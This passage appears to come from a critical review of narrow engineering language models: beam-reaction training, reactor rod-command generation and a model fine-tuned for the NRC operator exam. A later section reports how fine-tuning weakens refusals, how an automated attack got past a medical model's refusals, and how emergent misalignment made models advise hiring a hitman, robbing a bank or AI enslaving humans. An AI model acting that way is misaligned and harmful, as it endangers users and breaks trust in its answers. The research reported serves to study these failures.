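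### More training, the same reward and worse answers

After about 120 questions, the training reward stayed mostly between 0.6 and 0.85, while the model's output kept moving further from that of the original model. Performance on beams with several loads and consistency on the simplest beams continued to improve, but performance on beams with moved supports got worse. The best version could solve the symmetrical beam described above, but the final version gave no correct answer to it.

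No training question had a moved support, so this decline did not lower the reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a general reason to expect it: training that maximises the average reward favours the most common kinds of task and can erode rarer skills. Hage and Buehler also left out the penalty that developers can apply when a model drifts too far from its starting point, and they suggest adding one in future work.

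The final version is the better choice for beams with supports at both ends, but an intermediate version is better for beams whose supports may be anywhere. A developer who looked only at the training reward would see little difference between them.

General mathematical ability followed a similar course. Hage and Buehler tested the model on three sets of American competition problems:

| Test | Before training | Best version |
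|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (40 problems) | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 23.3% | 23.3% |

The gains were one more problem solved on the first test and two more on the second, which shows little more than that early training did no damage. Scores fell noticeably after about 200 training questions and further by the end. Hage and Buehler interpret this as catastrophic forgetting caused by specialisation. But they also plot results from Tina, a project that trained the same original model on mathematics by the same general method, and its gains in mathematics did not always last either. Some of the decline may come from prolonged training of this kind, whatever the subject.

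### Whether broader training prevents templates

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found a similar failure with much larger test sets of 1,024 problems each. They gave a model with seven billion weights a function's code and an output, and asked it to find two inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 90% on new functions of the same kind and over 80% when it had to find more than two inputs. It scored 6% when the input and output differed in length, which they never did in training.

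The model also worked backwards from the output in 85% of its answers on familiar problems, but in fewer than half on the three harder sets. In the rest, it guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of space. Pang and Wang partly fixed this by using problems with a single solution for half of the training set. These problems were less like the difficult test problems, but they encouraged the model to work backwards. Training on a wider range of problems improved results on the harder sets and left accuracy on familiar problems about the same, whereas the argument for narrow models implies that breadth reduces accuracy.

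A model may also keep the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem after training but not use it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to begin alternative solutions, but did not damage their ability to complete them. Supplying only the first operation raised the completion rate for neglected types of solution from 1.8% to 21.2%. By analogy, BeamPERL might do better on problems with moved supports if prompted to use the distance between them, though Hage and Buehler did not test this.

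Reinforcement learning against a solver doesn't always produce such narrow skills. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, trained five models on problems from a simulator that combined pulleys, blocks, slopes and other parts at random. None of the training problems came from real examinations, but scores on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points. The best model still reached only 40%, which is far too low for safety-critical work.

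They also removed problems that a model could solve by ignoring part of the system. Their software deleted one part or locked one joint, ran the simulation again and discarded the problem if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15% of the problems. An equivalent filter for beams would move the supports to the ends and discard any beam whose reactions did not change. It would discard the symmetrical test beam and all 189 of BeamPERL's training beams.

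Prabhudesai and colleagues also used larger models and about 6,400 training problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. It is still some evidence that solver rewards do not inevitably lead models to learn templates. Hage and Buehler leave open whether the method or the limited training data caused the failure, and propose adding more types of support and rewarding correct intermediate steps.

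A narrow model can be competent on only some of the questions in its field, which makes it hard to screen out the rest. A developer could accurately describe BeamPERL as a model for beam reactions, but a filter that admitted only questions about beams would let through every question with a moved support. To exclude these questions, the developer would have to filter by the positions of the supports. That requires knowing which features of a problem the model mishandles, which the developer can't learn from the subject of the training data or from the reward.

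## A compact model that proposes reactor control actions

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns a requested change in reactor power into a command for the control rods. The model has 360 million weights, about ten times as many as Mini-Enedina. Hage and Buehler used a solver to mark their model's answers during training, whereas Lee, Roy and colleagues used a reactor simulator to produce the training examples and then to test the finished model. In simulation, 97.4% of its commands brought the reactor to within 5% of the requested power.

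This figure measures whether the model's answers work, which none of Mini-Enedina's published metrics clearly does. But the simulated reactor started in the same state every time, and Lee and colleagues compared the model only with weak controllers. The result shows that a small, narrow model can learn this task, but not that the task needs a language model.

### One number in, six numbers out

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the power and withdrawing them raises it. Adjusting a reactor's output to match electricity demand is called load-following. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) describes load-following as simpler to model than starting a reactor up.

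Lee and colleagues simulated a pressurised-water reactor with KOMODO, an open-source program. The control rods move in two groups, or banks, whose positions run from 0 (fully inserted) to 180 (fully withdrawn). The model gives six numbers: a target position, a start time and a speed for each bank. KOMODO carries out the command and calculates the power at the end of a fixed period.

In an invented example, the model receives the powers 1.0 and 0.8 as a request to cut power by a fifth, and it answers 180, 0, 0, 85, 5, 2. This would leave bank 1 fully withdrawn and, after five seconds, start moving bank 2 to position 85 at two steps per second.

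In the main experiments, every request starts with power at 1.0, bank 1 at 180 and bank 2 at 100. Only the target power varies between requests, and it can be up to 50% above or below the initial power.

### Two training phases

Lee and colleagues started from SmolLM2-360M, a small general model, and wrote the numbers as text. In the first phase, they continued its pretraining on rod commands alone, so that it learned which values occur in a command and which go together. In the second phase, they added the powers and used LoRA to teach the model which commands belong to which target. Training on the largest dataset took six hours on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

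A version trained without the first phase succeeded in only 0.3% of tests, with a mean error of 235%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the task requires two separate phases, but the comparison doesn't quite show this, because that version also had less training overall. A fairer test would use the same total amount of training as the two-phase version, but in a single phase on complete records, including powers.

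In both phases, the model learns to predict the next token in records made with KOMODO, much as Mini-Enedina learned to predict Factorium's solutions. Neither phase rewards it for reaching the target. KOMODO tests the model's commands only after training, although Lee and colleagues describe the model as optimising its choice of commands.

### Why closeness to a recorded command is the wrong measure

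Many rod commands can produce the same power, whereas a loaded shaft has only one correct deflection. Suppose two records both reach 80% power, one by moving bank 1 from 180 to 120 and the other by moving bank 2 from 100 to 85. If the model gives the second command when the test record contains the first, it is off by 60 steps for bank 1 and 15 for bank 2, even though its command also reaches 80% power.

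A network trained to minimise this kind of error may learn to output a compromise between the two commands, because that can give the lowest average error. The midpoint would put bank 1 at 150 and bank 2 at about 92, a combination that is not guaranteed to reach 80% power. A language model can avoid this problem because it assigns probabilities to separate values and can pick either command whole, which is a good reason to use one here instead of a network that outputs six averages.

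Lee and colleagues therefore run each command in KOMODO and calculate

ε = |P_reached − P_target| / P_target

The main criterion for success is an error of 5% or less. When the training data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 scenarios, the success rate in KOMODO rose from 36.9% to 97.4%. But in test records where only bank 1 moves, the average error in the model's predicted position for that bank barely changed, going from 26 steps to 27. A developer who measured only the distance from recorded commands would have missed most of the improvement.

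However, the test looks only at final power, so a run with an acceptable final value would count as a success even if the power had overshot the target on the way or was still falling when the period ended. The test also relied on KOMODO for both the training data and the scoring, so it could not expose an error in KOMODO's physics.

### More training data and fewer large errors

Lee and colleagues trained the model on three sizes of dataset and ran 2,000 new simulations for each:

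| Result | 1,000 scenarios | 10,000 scenarios | 100,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of target | 6.0% | 26.2% | 92.0% |
| Within 5% of target | 36.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Runs more than 10% off | 771 | 89 | 0 |
| Within 5%, power change under 10% | 50.1% | 76.5% | 86% |
| Within 5%, power change of 10–30% | 31.2% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Within 5%, power change of 30–50% | 36.2% | 86.9% | 100% |

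The mean error fell from 10.05% with the smallest dataset to 0.61% with the largest. The fall in large errors matters more for safety, because a reactor's protection system may respond to a single large deviation even when the mean error is low.

The extra data reduced these errors unevenly. With 1,000 scenarios, the model made large errors with every type of command. With 10,000, 68 of the 89 large errors came from commands that moved both banks together, although the model gave only 113 such commands in 2,000 runs. For commands that moved bank 2 alone, the number of large errors fell from 576 to 4. Adding examples of the difficult commands may therefore do more to remove the last rare errors than enlarging the whole dataset, though Lee and colleagues did not try this.

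After training on 100,000 scenarios, the model no longer made large errors in 2,000 test runs, although the true error rate could still be about one in 700. The test requests all resembled the training requests and began from the same state.

Lee and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how sudden the improvement was. In their results, they call it a "phase transition" between 10,000 and 100,000 scenarios, based on a growth exponent of 1.24 for success within 1%. In their discussion, they calculate the same exponent as 0.55 and describe a smooth curve. The second value is correct, since log₁₀(92.0/26.2) is 0.55. Pass rates can also jump when the underlying errors shrink gradually. If every error fell from 1.2% to 0.9%, success within 1% would rise from zero to 100%.

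### The remaining misses

The best version missed the 5% band in 53 of 2,000 runs. All of these misses were on requests to change the power by less than 10%, and 52 of them came from commands that moved both banks at once. The model gave 75 such commands and only 23 succeeded, even though about 30% of its training examples were of this type. (The counts are not fully consistent, because the paper elsewhere gives success rates for single-bank commands that imply about 20 more misses.)

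The misses do not fit Lee and colleagues' comparison of the model to an experienced operator who moves both banks only when one is not enough. At least 52 of the 75 commands that moved both banks were responses to requests for small changes, which one bank should be able to handle most easily.

The commands that missed the 5% band were off by between 5% and 10%, which can leave the reactor further from its target than no command would. If the request is to raise power by 3%, leaving the rods alone gives an error of 2.9% and counts as a success. A controller that never moved the rods would therefore pass every request for a change of less than about 5%. Measuring the error against the size of the requested change would be more informative for small adjustments.

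The paper also states at one point that the worst error was under 2%. This can't be right, because 53 runs missed by more than 5%, and the paper reports a 99th-percentile error of 7.22%.

### Why the model usually moves one bank

In the training data, about 30% of commands moved bank 1 alone, about 30% moved bank 2 alone and about 30% moved both at once. The other 10% moved both banks at different times. The trained model moved bank 2 alone in 76.1% of tests and moved only one bank, either 1 or 2, in about 96%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which commands are most reliable.

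The model's preference for moving bank 2 alone can't have come from learning which commands are reliable. It was already there after training on 1,000 scenarios, when the model moved bank 2 alone in 78% of tests and most of those commands failed. The model also had no failed commands to learn from, because Lee and colleagues trained it only on successful ones. The preference is therefore no reason to expect the model to avoid risky commands in new situations.

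The fixed starting positions offer a simpler explanation. Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn, so moving it alone can only lower the power. Every training example that raises the power therefore moves bank 2, alone or together with bank 1. The dataset is balanced overall but not for each target. Bank 2 also starts partly inserted, where each step has a strong effect.

The order of the numbers may contribute too. Each command gives bank 1's position first. That number should be 180 whenever bank 2 moves alone, but it can take many values in the other examples. This makes 180 the most likely first number even though most examples move bank 1. If the software picks the most probable value at each step, the model will tend to leave bank 1 where it is. Putting bank 2 first would show whether the order matters.

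Lee and colleagues tested the starting positions by training another version on 50,000 of the original scenarios and 50,000 with the two banks' starting positions swapped. They also added the starting positions to this version's input.

| Result | Original start | Swapped start |
|---|---|---|
| Moved bank 1 alone | 18.4% | 41.4% |
| Moved bank 2 alone | 79.6% | 47.1% |
| Moved both at once | 0.1% | 11.6% |
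| Within 1% of target | 67.3% | 58.4% |
| Within 5% of target | 99.6% | 90.3% |
| Largest error | 10.5% | 21.2% |

The swap changed the model's behaviour a great deal, so the starting positions explain much of the original preference. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned to move whichever bank has the stronger effect. But even when bank 1 was in the better position, the model moved bank 2 alone slightly more often. They attribute the imbalance to the simulated core, where fine control is harder with bank 1 because it has six rod assemblies and bank 2 has four.

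Accuracy also fell when the model covered a second starting state. At the original start, success within 1% fell from 92.0% to 67.3%, and at the swapped start about 36 of 2,000 runs were more than 10% off. The drop may have come from the added breadth, as the argument that breadth reduces accuracy would predict, or from having only half as many examples of each starting state. Training the new version on 100,000 examples of each would show which was responsible.

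A more basic limitation is that the main model's input does not include the rod positions, so it gives the same command for a given target wherever the rods are. Suppose it answers a request for less power by sending bank 2 to position 80. If bank 2 is at 100, this pushes the rods in by 20 steps. If bank 2 is at 60, the same command pulls them out by 20 steps and raises the power. A real reactor can run at the same power with its rods in different positions, depending on the age of the fuel and other conditions. As with BeamPERL's supports, the training data held the starting rod positions fixed, although the right command depends on them.

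### Transfer to a second simulator

Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with PyRK, a simulator that treats the reactor core as a single point, so it does not calculate how power varies across the core. The model now had to give two numbers, the change in reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away) and how long that change lasts. After the model was trained on 10,000 scenarios, more than 94% of its commands came within 1% of the target.

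They take this as evidence that the model had learned principles of reactor behaviour that carry over between simulators. But they repeated both training phases with PyRK data, so the result shows only that the training method carried over. To show that knowledge had transferred, they would have to find that a model already trained on KOMODO needed fewer PyRK examples than one that was not. The PyRK task was also easier in some ways. The model had to output two numbers instead of six, and it only had to lower the power because every reactivity change in the dataset was negative.

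In another extension, the time at which KOMODO measured the power varied between 60 and 100 seconds. Trained on 10,000 scenarios, this version came within 5% of the target in 83.4% of tests and within 1% in 22.4%. The fixed-time model trained on the same number of scenarios did only slightly better, at 83.9% and 26.2%. Lee and colleagues describe the variable-time results as a loss of precision, but most of the gap between this version and the best model could come from training on a tenth of the data.

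### Comparison with other controllers

Lee and colleagues compared the model with two rules that move the rods in proportion to the requested change in power. A rule with one multiplier met the 5% tolerance in 40.7% of tests. A rule with six multipliers, for small, medium and large changes in each direction, met it in 75.8% after tuning on only 40 simulations. The second rule succeeded every time in four of the six categories but only 16.9% of the time on large reductions.

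According to Lee and colleagues, no proportional rule could have done better on large reductions, because rods lose their effect deep in the core. But their model succeeded on all the large changes using the same two banks, so suitable commands clearly existed. The tuning simulations also inserted the rods by no more than 25 steps, so the rule may have been poorly calibrated for deeper insertions.

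Neither rule is a conventional controller, which would measure the power continuously and correct the rods as it goes. KOMODO doesn't allow this because it accepts one command and returns one final power. Lee and colleagues explain that "closed-loop" in their tests refers to running the command in a simulator, not to feedback. They acknowledge that modern controllers routinely outperform a rule with a single multiplier, and leave a comparison with those controllers to a later study.

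Automatic power control doesn't depend on a language model, and other methods have already been used on a real reactor. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* reported in July 2026 that Idaho National Laboratory and its partners had remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. They used an automatic digital control loop first and then a reinforcement learning model, while the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. The demonstration doesn't show how those controllers would score on Lee and colleagues' test.

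The evaluation lacks an even simpler comparison with a program that finds the training record whose power is closest to the target and repeats its command. This could work because only the target power varies. The starting state is fixed and KOMODO always gives the same result for the same command, so the reactor would reach the recorded power again. If 1,000 records covered the range from 0.5 to 1.5 fairly evenly, neighbouring powers would be about 0.001 apart. Nearly every request would then have a match within 1%, as long as each record contained the power that its command actually produced. The language model trained on 1,000 scenarios came within 1% of the target in 6.0% of tests.

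A lookup table would become impractical if the input also included rod positions, fuel age, temperatures and recent power history, because five inputs with 100 possible values each give ten billion combinations. A trained model might be useful then, since it can estimate answers between the recorded cases. But that task is much harder than the one on which this model scored 97.4%, and adding just one more starting state brought large errors back.

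Lee and colleagues did not test a general model on the task either. They cite scores of 50–53% for general models that estimate physical quantities from video, but estimating speeds from video is a different skill from choosing a rod command. A fair comparison would give a general model some of the same records, and perhaps let it run KOMODO and correct its first attempt. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether specialising the model made it more reliable than the alternatives. The specialised model also began as a general one, so the results don't show any benefit from excluding general text.

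### Conditions outside the test

Lee and colleagues did not test faulty sensors, damaged rod drives, abnormal reactor states, or sequences of commands in which each step starts where the last one ended. Errors could accumulate over such a sequence, and after the first step the rods would usually no longer be at the positions the main model assumes. The test also left out limits that operators have to respect, such as thermal margins and the distribution of power along the core.

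The model's output includes no measure of confidence. An operator who asked for an 80% reduction, well outside the training range, could receive six numbers in the fixed format and have no way to tell from them that the command might be unreliable.

Lee and colleagues propose that the model suggest commands, which software would run in a detailed simulator before a person approved one. They do not claim that the model is ready to control a plant. The simulator check would catch all 53 misses if the simulator matched the reactor. An operator could also do without the model in simple cases, because a program could use the simulator to try a few positions for bank 2 and close in on the target. A faulty sensor or a jammed rod could defeat both approaches, because the simulated reactor would be in a different state from the real one.

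## A general model fine-tuned for the reactor operator examination

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tests a general model before and after fine-tuning, using 697 questions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had set for trainee reactor operators. The model, Gemma 4 31B, has 31 billion weights and accepts images as well as text. It answered 51.94% of the questions correctly at first and 75.61% after fine-tuning on similar questions. With retrieval added, it reached 79.77%, just below the 80% that a human candidate needs. By comparison, BeamPERL's before-and-after test covered only 24 beams, and Mini-Enedina's developers did not compare it with a general model.

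This is good evidence that training a general model on a field makes it more accurate in that field. It is weaker evidence for restricting a model to one field, because the fine-tuned model kept its general training and Hwang and colleagues did not test it on any other subject.

### The examination and the training

The Generic Fundamentals Examination covers plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Each paper has 50 questions with four options each. A question might ask what happens to the flow through a pump when an operator partly closes a valve downstream. Candidates need 80% on a single paper, and examiners may not round a score up. The examination leaves out emergency procedures and the systems of any particular plant, so candidates also had to pass a site-specific written examination and an operating test.

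The NRC set separate exam papers for pressurised-water reactors and for boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water boils inside the core. Hwang and colleagues used all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, except for three questions marked as deleted in the public copies. The NRC ended the examination in 2022.

Most of the questions come from two public question banks, which together hold 4,289 items. Hwang and colleagues removed every item whose wording matched a test question. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger general model, the remaining questions with the correct answers and passages from reference handbooks, and had it explain each answer step by step. They used LoRA to train Gemma on the resulting 3,577 explained questions.

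For retrieval, Hwang and colleagues used seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks that the NRC recommends to candidates. They tried dividing the handbooks into overlapping passages of 1,000 characters and dividing them at section headings. Software ranked the passages by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and passed the four highest-ranked to the model.

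| Version | Text questions | Questions with figures | All questions | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.24% | 71.32% | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, retrieval of fixed-size pieces | 62.21% | 62.50% | 62.27% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, retrieval of sections | 62.92% | 71.32% | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned model | 78.07% | 65.44% | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, retrieval of fixed-size pieces | 82.53% | 68.38% | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |
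| Fine-tuned, retrieval of sections | 79.68% | 69.12% | 77.62% | 5 of 14 |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. Retrieval added 10 to 13 percentage points to the original model's score but only 2 to 4 to the fine-tuned model's, probably because that model had already learned much of the handbooks' content from the bank questions.

### How close the model came to passing

The 95% confidence interval for the best version runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so the results do not show whether its true accuracy is above or below the pass mark. The number of passes is also uncertain, because three of the eight passes had the minimum score and two of the six failures missed by one question. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass about eight of these 14 papers on average. To pass 19 papers in 20, it would need a chance of about 87%.

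Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the model passes the examination. They write that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified. The best version still got 141 questions wrong, about one in five, and they recommend it only as an assistant to a licensed operator.

The best version's result may also be partly luck. The other fine-tuned versions, including two that saw retrieved passages during training, passed only four or five papers each. Each version came from a single training run, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that another run could shift the scores by two or three points. They found that sections work better before fine-tuning and fixed-size pieces work better after it, but the differences were about that small.

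### What a same-model comparison isolates

Hwang and colleagues compared a general model with a fine-tuned version of it, keeping the starting weights, questions, software settings and marking the same, so the rise from 51.94% to 75.61% must come from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answered 165 more of the 697 questions correctly, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Without a comparison, a narrow model's high score could be due to its size, its training data, the questions or the marking, and comparing it with an unrelated general model changes several of these at once.

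The comparison doesn't show whether the fine-tuning taught the model more about reactors or made it better at working through this kind of multiple-choice question. Training another copy of Gemma on 3,577 questions with explanations from a different examination, such as one in medicine, would help separate the two. If that copy also improved on the reactor examination, some of the gain would not come from learning about reactors.

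Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from answer formatting rather than added knowledge. The original model did much worse on text questions than on questions with figures, which is odd for a language model. The marking software looked first for an explicit statement of the answer and, if it found none, took an option letter from the end of the response. It found a letter in nearly every response, but that letter may not always have been the model's final answer. Every training explanation ended with the same explicit statement of the correct option, so fine-tuning would have fixed any such problem along with any gaps in knowledge. Much of BeamPERL's early improvement came from formatting too. Checking a sample of the original model's wrong answers by hand would show whether marking errors lowered its score.

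The comparison also does not support the idea that a model becomes more accurate by covering fewer fields. Fine-tuning added reactor questions to a model that had already learned from broad text, and did not deliberately remove anything. The explanations also came from another general model. It is equally plausible that broad pretraining let the model learn a good deal of reactor engineering from fewer than 4,000 examples, whereas the model that Anwar and colleagues trained from scratch on a reactor textbook could not write coherent sentences about the subject.

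### Overlap with the question bank

Overlap between training and test questions would exaggerate the benefit of specialising, because it would raise only the score after fine-tuning. The risk is considerable here because the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions in each exam directly from the question bank, modified five others and wrote only five from scratch.

Removing the 40 exact matches can still leave altered versions of training questions in the test. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured how similar each of the 124 test questions with no exact match in the bank was to its closest training question. On a scale where 1 means near-identical wording, 62 scored above 0.90 and another 31 scored between 0.75 and 0.90. Leaving out all 93 barely changed the best version's accuracy, which went from 79.77% to 79.80%, and raised the number of passes from eight to nine.

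This check is reassuring about those 93 questions, but they are only a small part of the test. Hwang and colleagues removed the bank's exact matches for the other 573 questions from the training data, but they did not check whether the bank also held reworded versions or the same problems with different numbers. Any such versions stayed in the training data, and the 573 questions make up 95% of the 604 left in the restricted test. A stricter test would group similar questions before splitting them, so that no group appeared in both the training and test data.

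In another respect, the test was harder for the model than for people. The banks are public and the pass mark is 40 out of 50, so a candidate who had memorised the banks could have passed on the bank questions alone. The model had to answer those questions without having seen them in fine-tuning. So the shared pass mark doesn't put the model and human candidates on quite the same terms, although Hwang and colleagues present it that way.

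### A loss inside the field

The overall improvement came entirely from text questions. Fine-tuning without retrieval raised the number of correct answers on these from 265 to 438 out of 561, but lowered it from 97 to 89 out of 136 on questions with figures, such as piping diagrams and graphs. Adding retrieval brought the number for questions with figures back up to 93 or 94, still below the original model's score.

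Hwang and colleagues urge caution in comparing questions with and without figures. Figures appear in 29.7% of questions about components but only 6.1% of those about reactor theory, so the comparison is partly one between subjects. Only 136 questions have figures, which makes each score on them uncertain by about eight percentage points. Hwang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed the relative difficulty of the two groups, but they draw no conclusion about the size of the change.

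The first caution matters less for the comparison before and after fine-tuning, because the model answered the same 136 questions both times. The second still applies, since a net loss of eight questions could be chance. It is clearer that the model improved greatly on text but not on figures, even though 652 of its training examples included an image. Hwang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the network fixed, so any change must come from how the rest of the network used that part's output.

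A developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen a gain of 24 points and released the fine-tuned model, even though an operator who relied on it to read diagrams might have been better off with the original. The conjectured trade-off between accuracy and breadth has the same problem because it uses a single accuracy for each field, and accuracy on "reactor fundamentals" can rise while one of the skills within it gets worse.

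### Running the model without a network

Like Anwar and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues wanted a model that a nuclear operator could run without sending plant documents to an outside company. They add that regulators want to be able to inspect a system's weights, training data and reference documents in one place. The fine-tuned model meets both conditions. It runs on a single Apple workstation with 128 GB of memory and needs no network connection.

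For this reason, Hwang and colleagues excluded closed frontier models, the most capable commercial systems. This is a sound reason not to install them in a plant, but a poor one for leaving them out of the test, because the examination papers are public and sending them to a commercial service would not have revealed anything confidential. Even a score for Gemini 3 Flash, which they were already using, would have helped show how much accuracy an operator gives up by staying offline. Frontier models have since become the main competitors to specialised nuclear document tools, which the next section discusses.

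An outside model wrote the explanations, so the development process was less independent than the finished system. This was acceptable because the questions were public, but an operator who wanted to train on confidential procedures would need people, or a model on its own computers, to write the explanations.

### Side effects of harmless training data

A nuclear operator would probably fine-tune a model on correct and harmless material. Even then, fine-tuning may cause the model to lose earlier abilities, and it may make the model more willing to answer requests it should refuse.

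LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out, because the model uses the added weights for every question, whatever the subject. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used a version of LoRA to train three small models on health, legal and financial data, then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training on health or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 0.02 after training on law or finance. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a developer can't infer it from results on another model.

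Refusals weaken for a related reason. Further training on examples in which the model always complies can undo some of what it learned in post-training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as well established even when the new data is entirely harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) provides the example closest to engineering calculations. LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though training on harmful examples weakened them more.

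The size of the effect varies. In the two of Paramkusham's models that had safety training, the share of 200 harmful requests that the model answered rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average, although it rose by 10.3 points for Gemma-2 2B trained on health data. Comparisons of medical models with the general models behind them are also mixed:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, found that safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger Qwen3-32B.
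- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure, including how it handled contradictions.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models became safer and three became less safe, while the result for a fifth depended on the model's size.

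Refusals are also easy to measure badly. Paramkusham's software recognised them by phrases such as "I can't", but at first it missed those written with a curly apostrophe. This made Llama 3.2 1B appear to answer several times as many harmful requests as it did. Results also depend on the requests used. Chhabra and colleagues tested a medical version of Llama 2 that refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated attack got past its refusals 31% of the time. The attack's success rate fell to 4% when they edited the weights directly to restore the original model's internal signal for refusal.

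These studies mostly concern requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for a crime. A narrow engineering model more often needs to refuse questions that are outside its field or lack enough information, and it is unclear whether the findings apply to those refusals. The examination model's training data still gives some cause for concern, because all 3,577 explanations ended by choosing an option. None showed a case where the right response was to say that the question had no answer, which could have made the model more likely to answer every question. Hwang and colleagues did not test for this, and a multiple-choice examination can't reveal it because a blank answer scores zero.

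### Misbehaviour that spreads from wrong answers

A stranger side effect seems to occur only when the training data is flawed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original model gave no harmful answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

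In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so programming data alone does not cause it. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, since giving someone insecure code without warning looks malicious but supplying it on request doesn't.

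Emergent misalignment is also different from weakened refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Models trained to comply with harmful requests showed the reverse pattern. A developer who tested only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Engineering data can also trigger emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) created sets of correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including mathematics, science and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones,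 though this may be partly because the models trained on obvious mistakes gave more absurd answers, which the scoring counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Later studies have found the effect in other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training the open model OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its rate of misaligned answers from less than 5% to more than 40%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) includes misaligned versions of Gemma 3 27B, an earlier relative of the examination model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

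A few mistakes in a technical dataset probably carry little risk of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Wang and colleagues also removed the effect by further training on about 200 harmless examples. Emergent misalignment is unlikely in the examination model because its training data came from official questions with known answers. More than a hundred of those questions had lost some or all of their separately listed options, but these were formatting errors rather than harmful advice.

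An error in a solver could be more serious, since it might make every training example wrong in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would cause emergent misalignment. Most of the incorrect answers in these experiments were intentionally wrong ones written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers from people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Solver errors might likewise lead only to wrong calculations, though these would still be dangerous in a reactor or a bridge.

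### Looking for the changes inside the model

Inspecting the network itself could reveal changes from fine-tuning that an examination may miss. Wang and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment. They used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

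In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025), who also worked on the examination study, looked for nuclear knowledge instead. Lee fine-tuned Gemma-3-1b-it, a general model with about a billion weights, on question-and-answer pairs about boiling-water reactors. GPT-4o had written the 1,304 pairs from technical documents, and Lee held back a fifth for testing.

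Lee then compared the average activity of each neuron (a single unit of the network) in the last processing layer before and after fine-tuning. Six neurons had changed markedly; five had become more active and one less active. To test whether they mattered, Lee set their output to zero and scored the model's answers with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on how many short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference answer.

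| Version | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned, all six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

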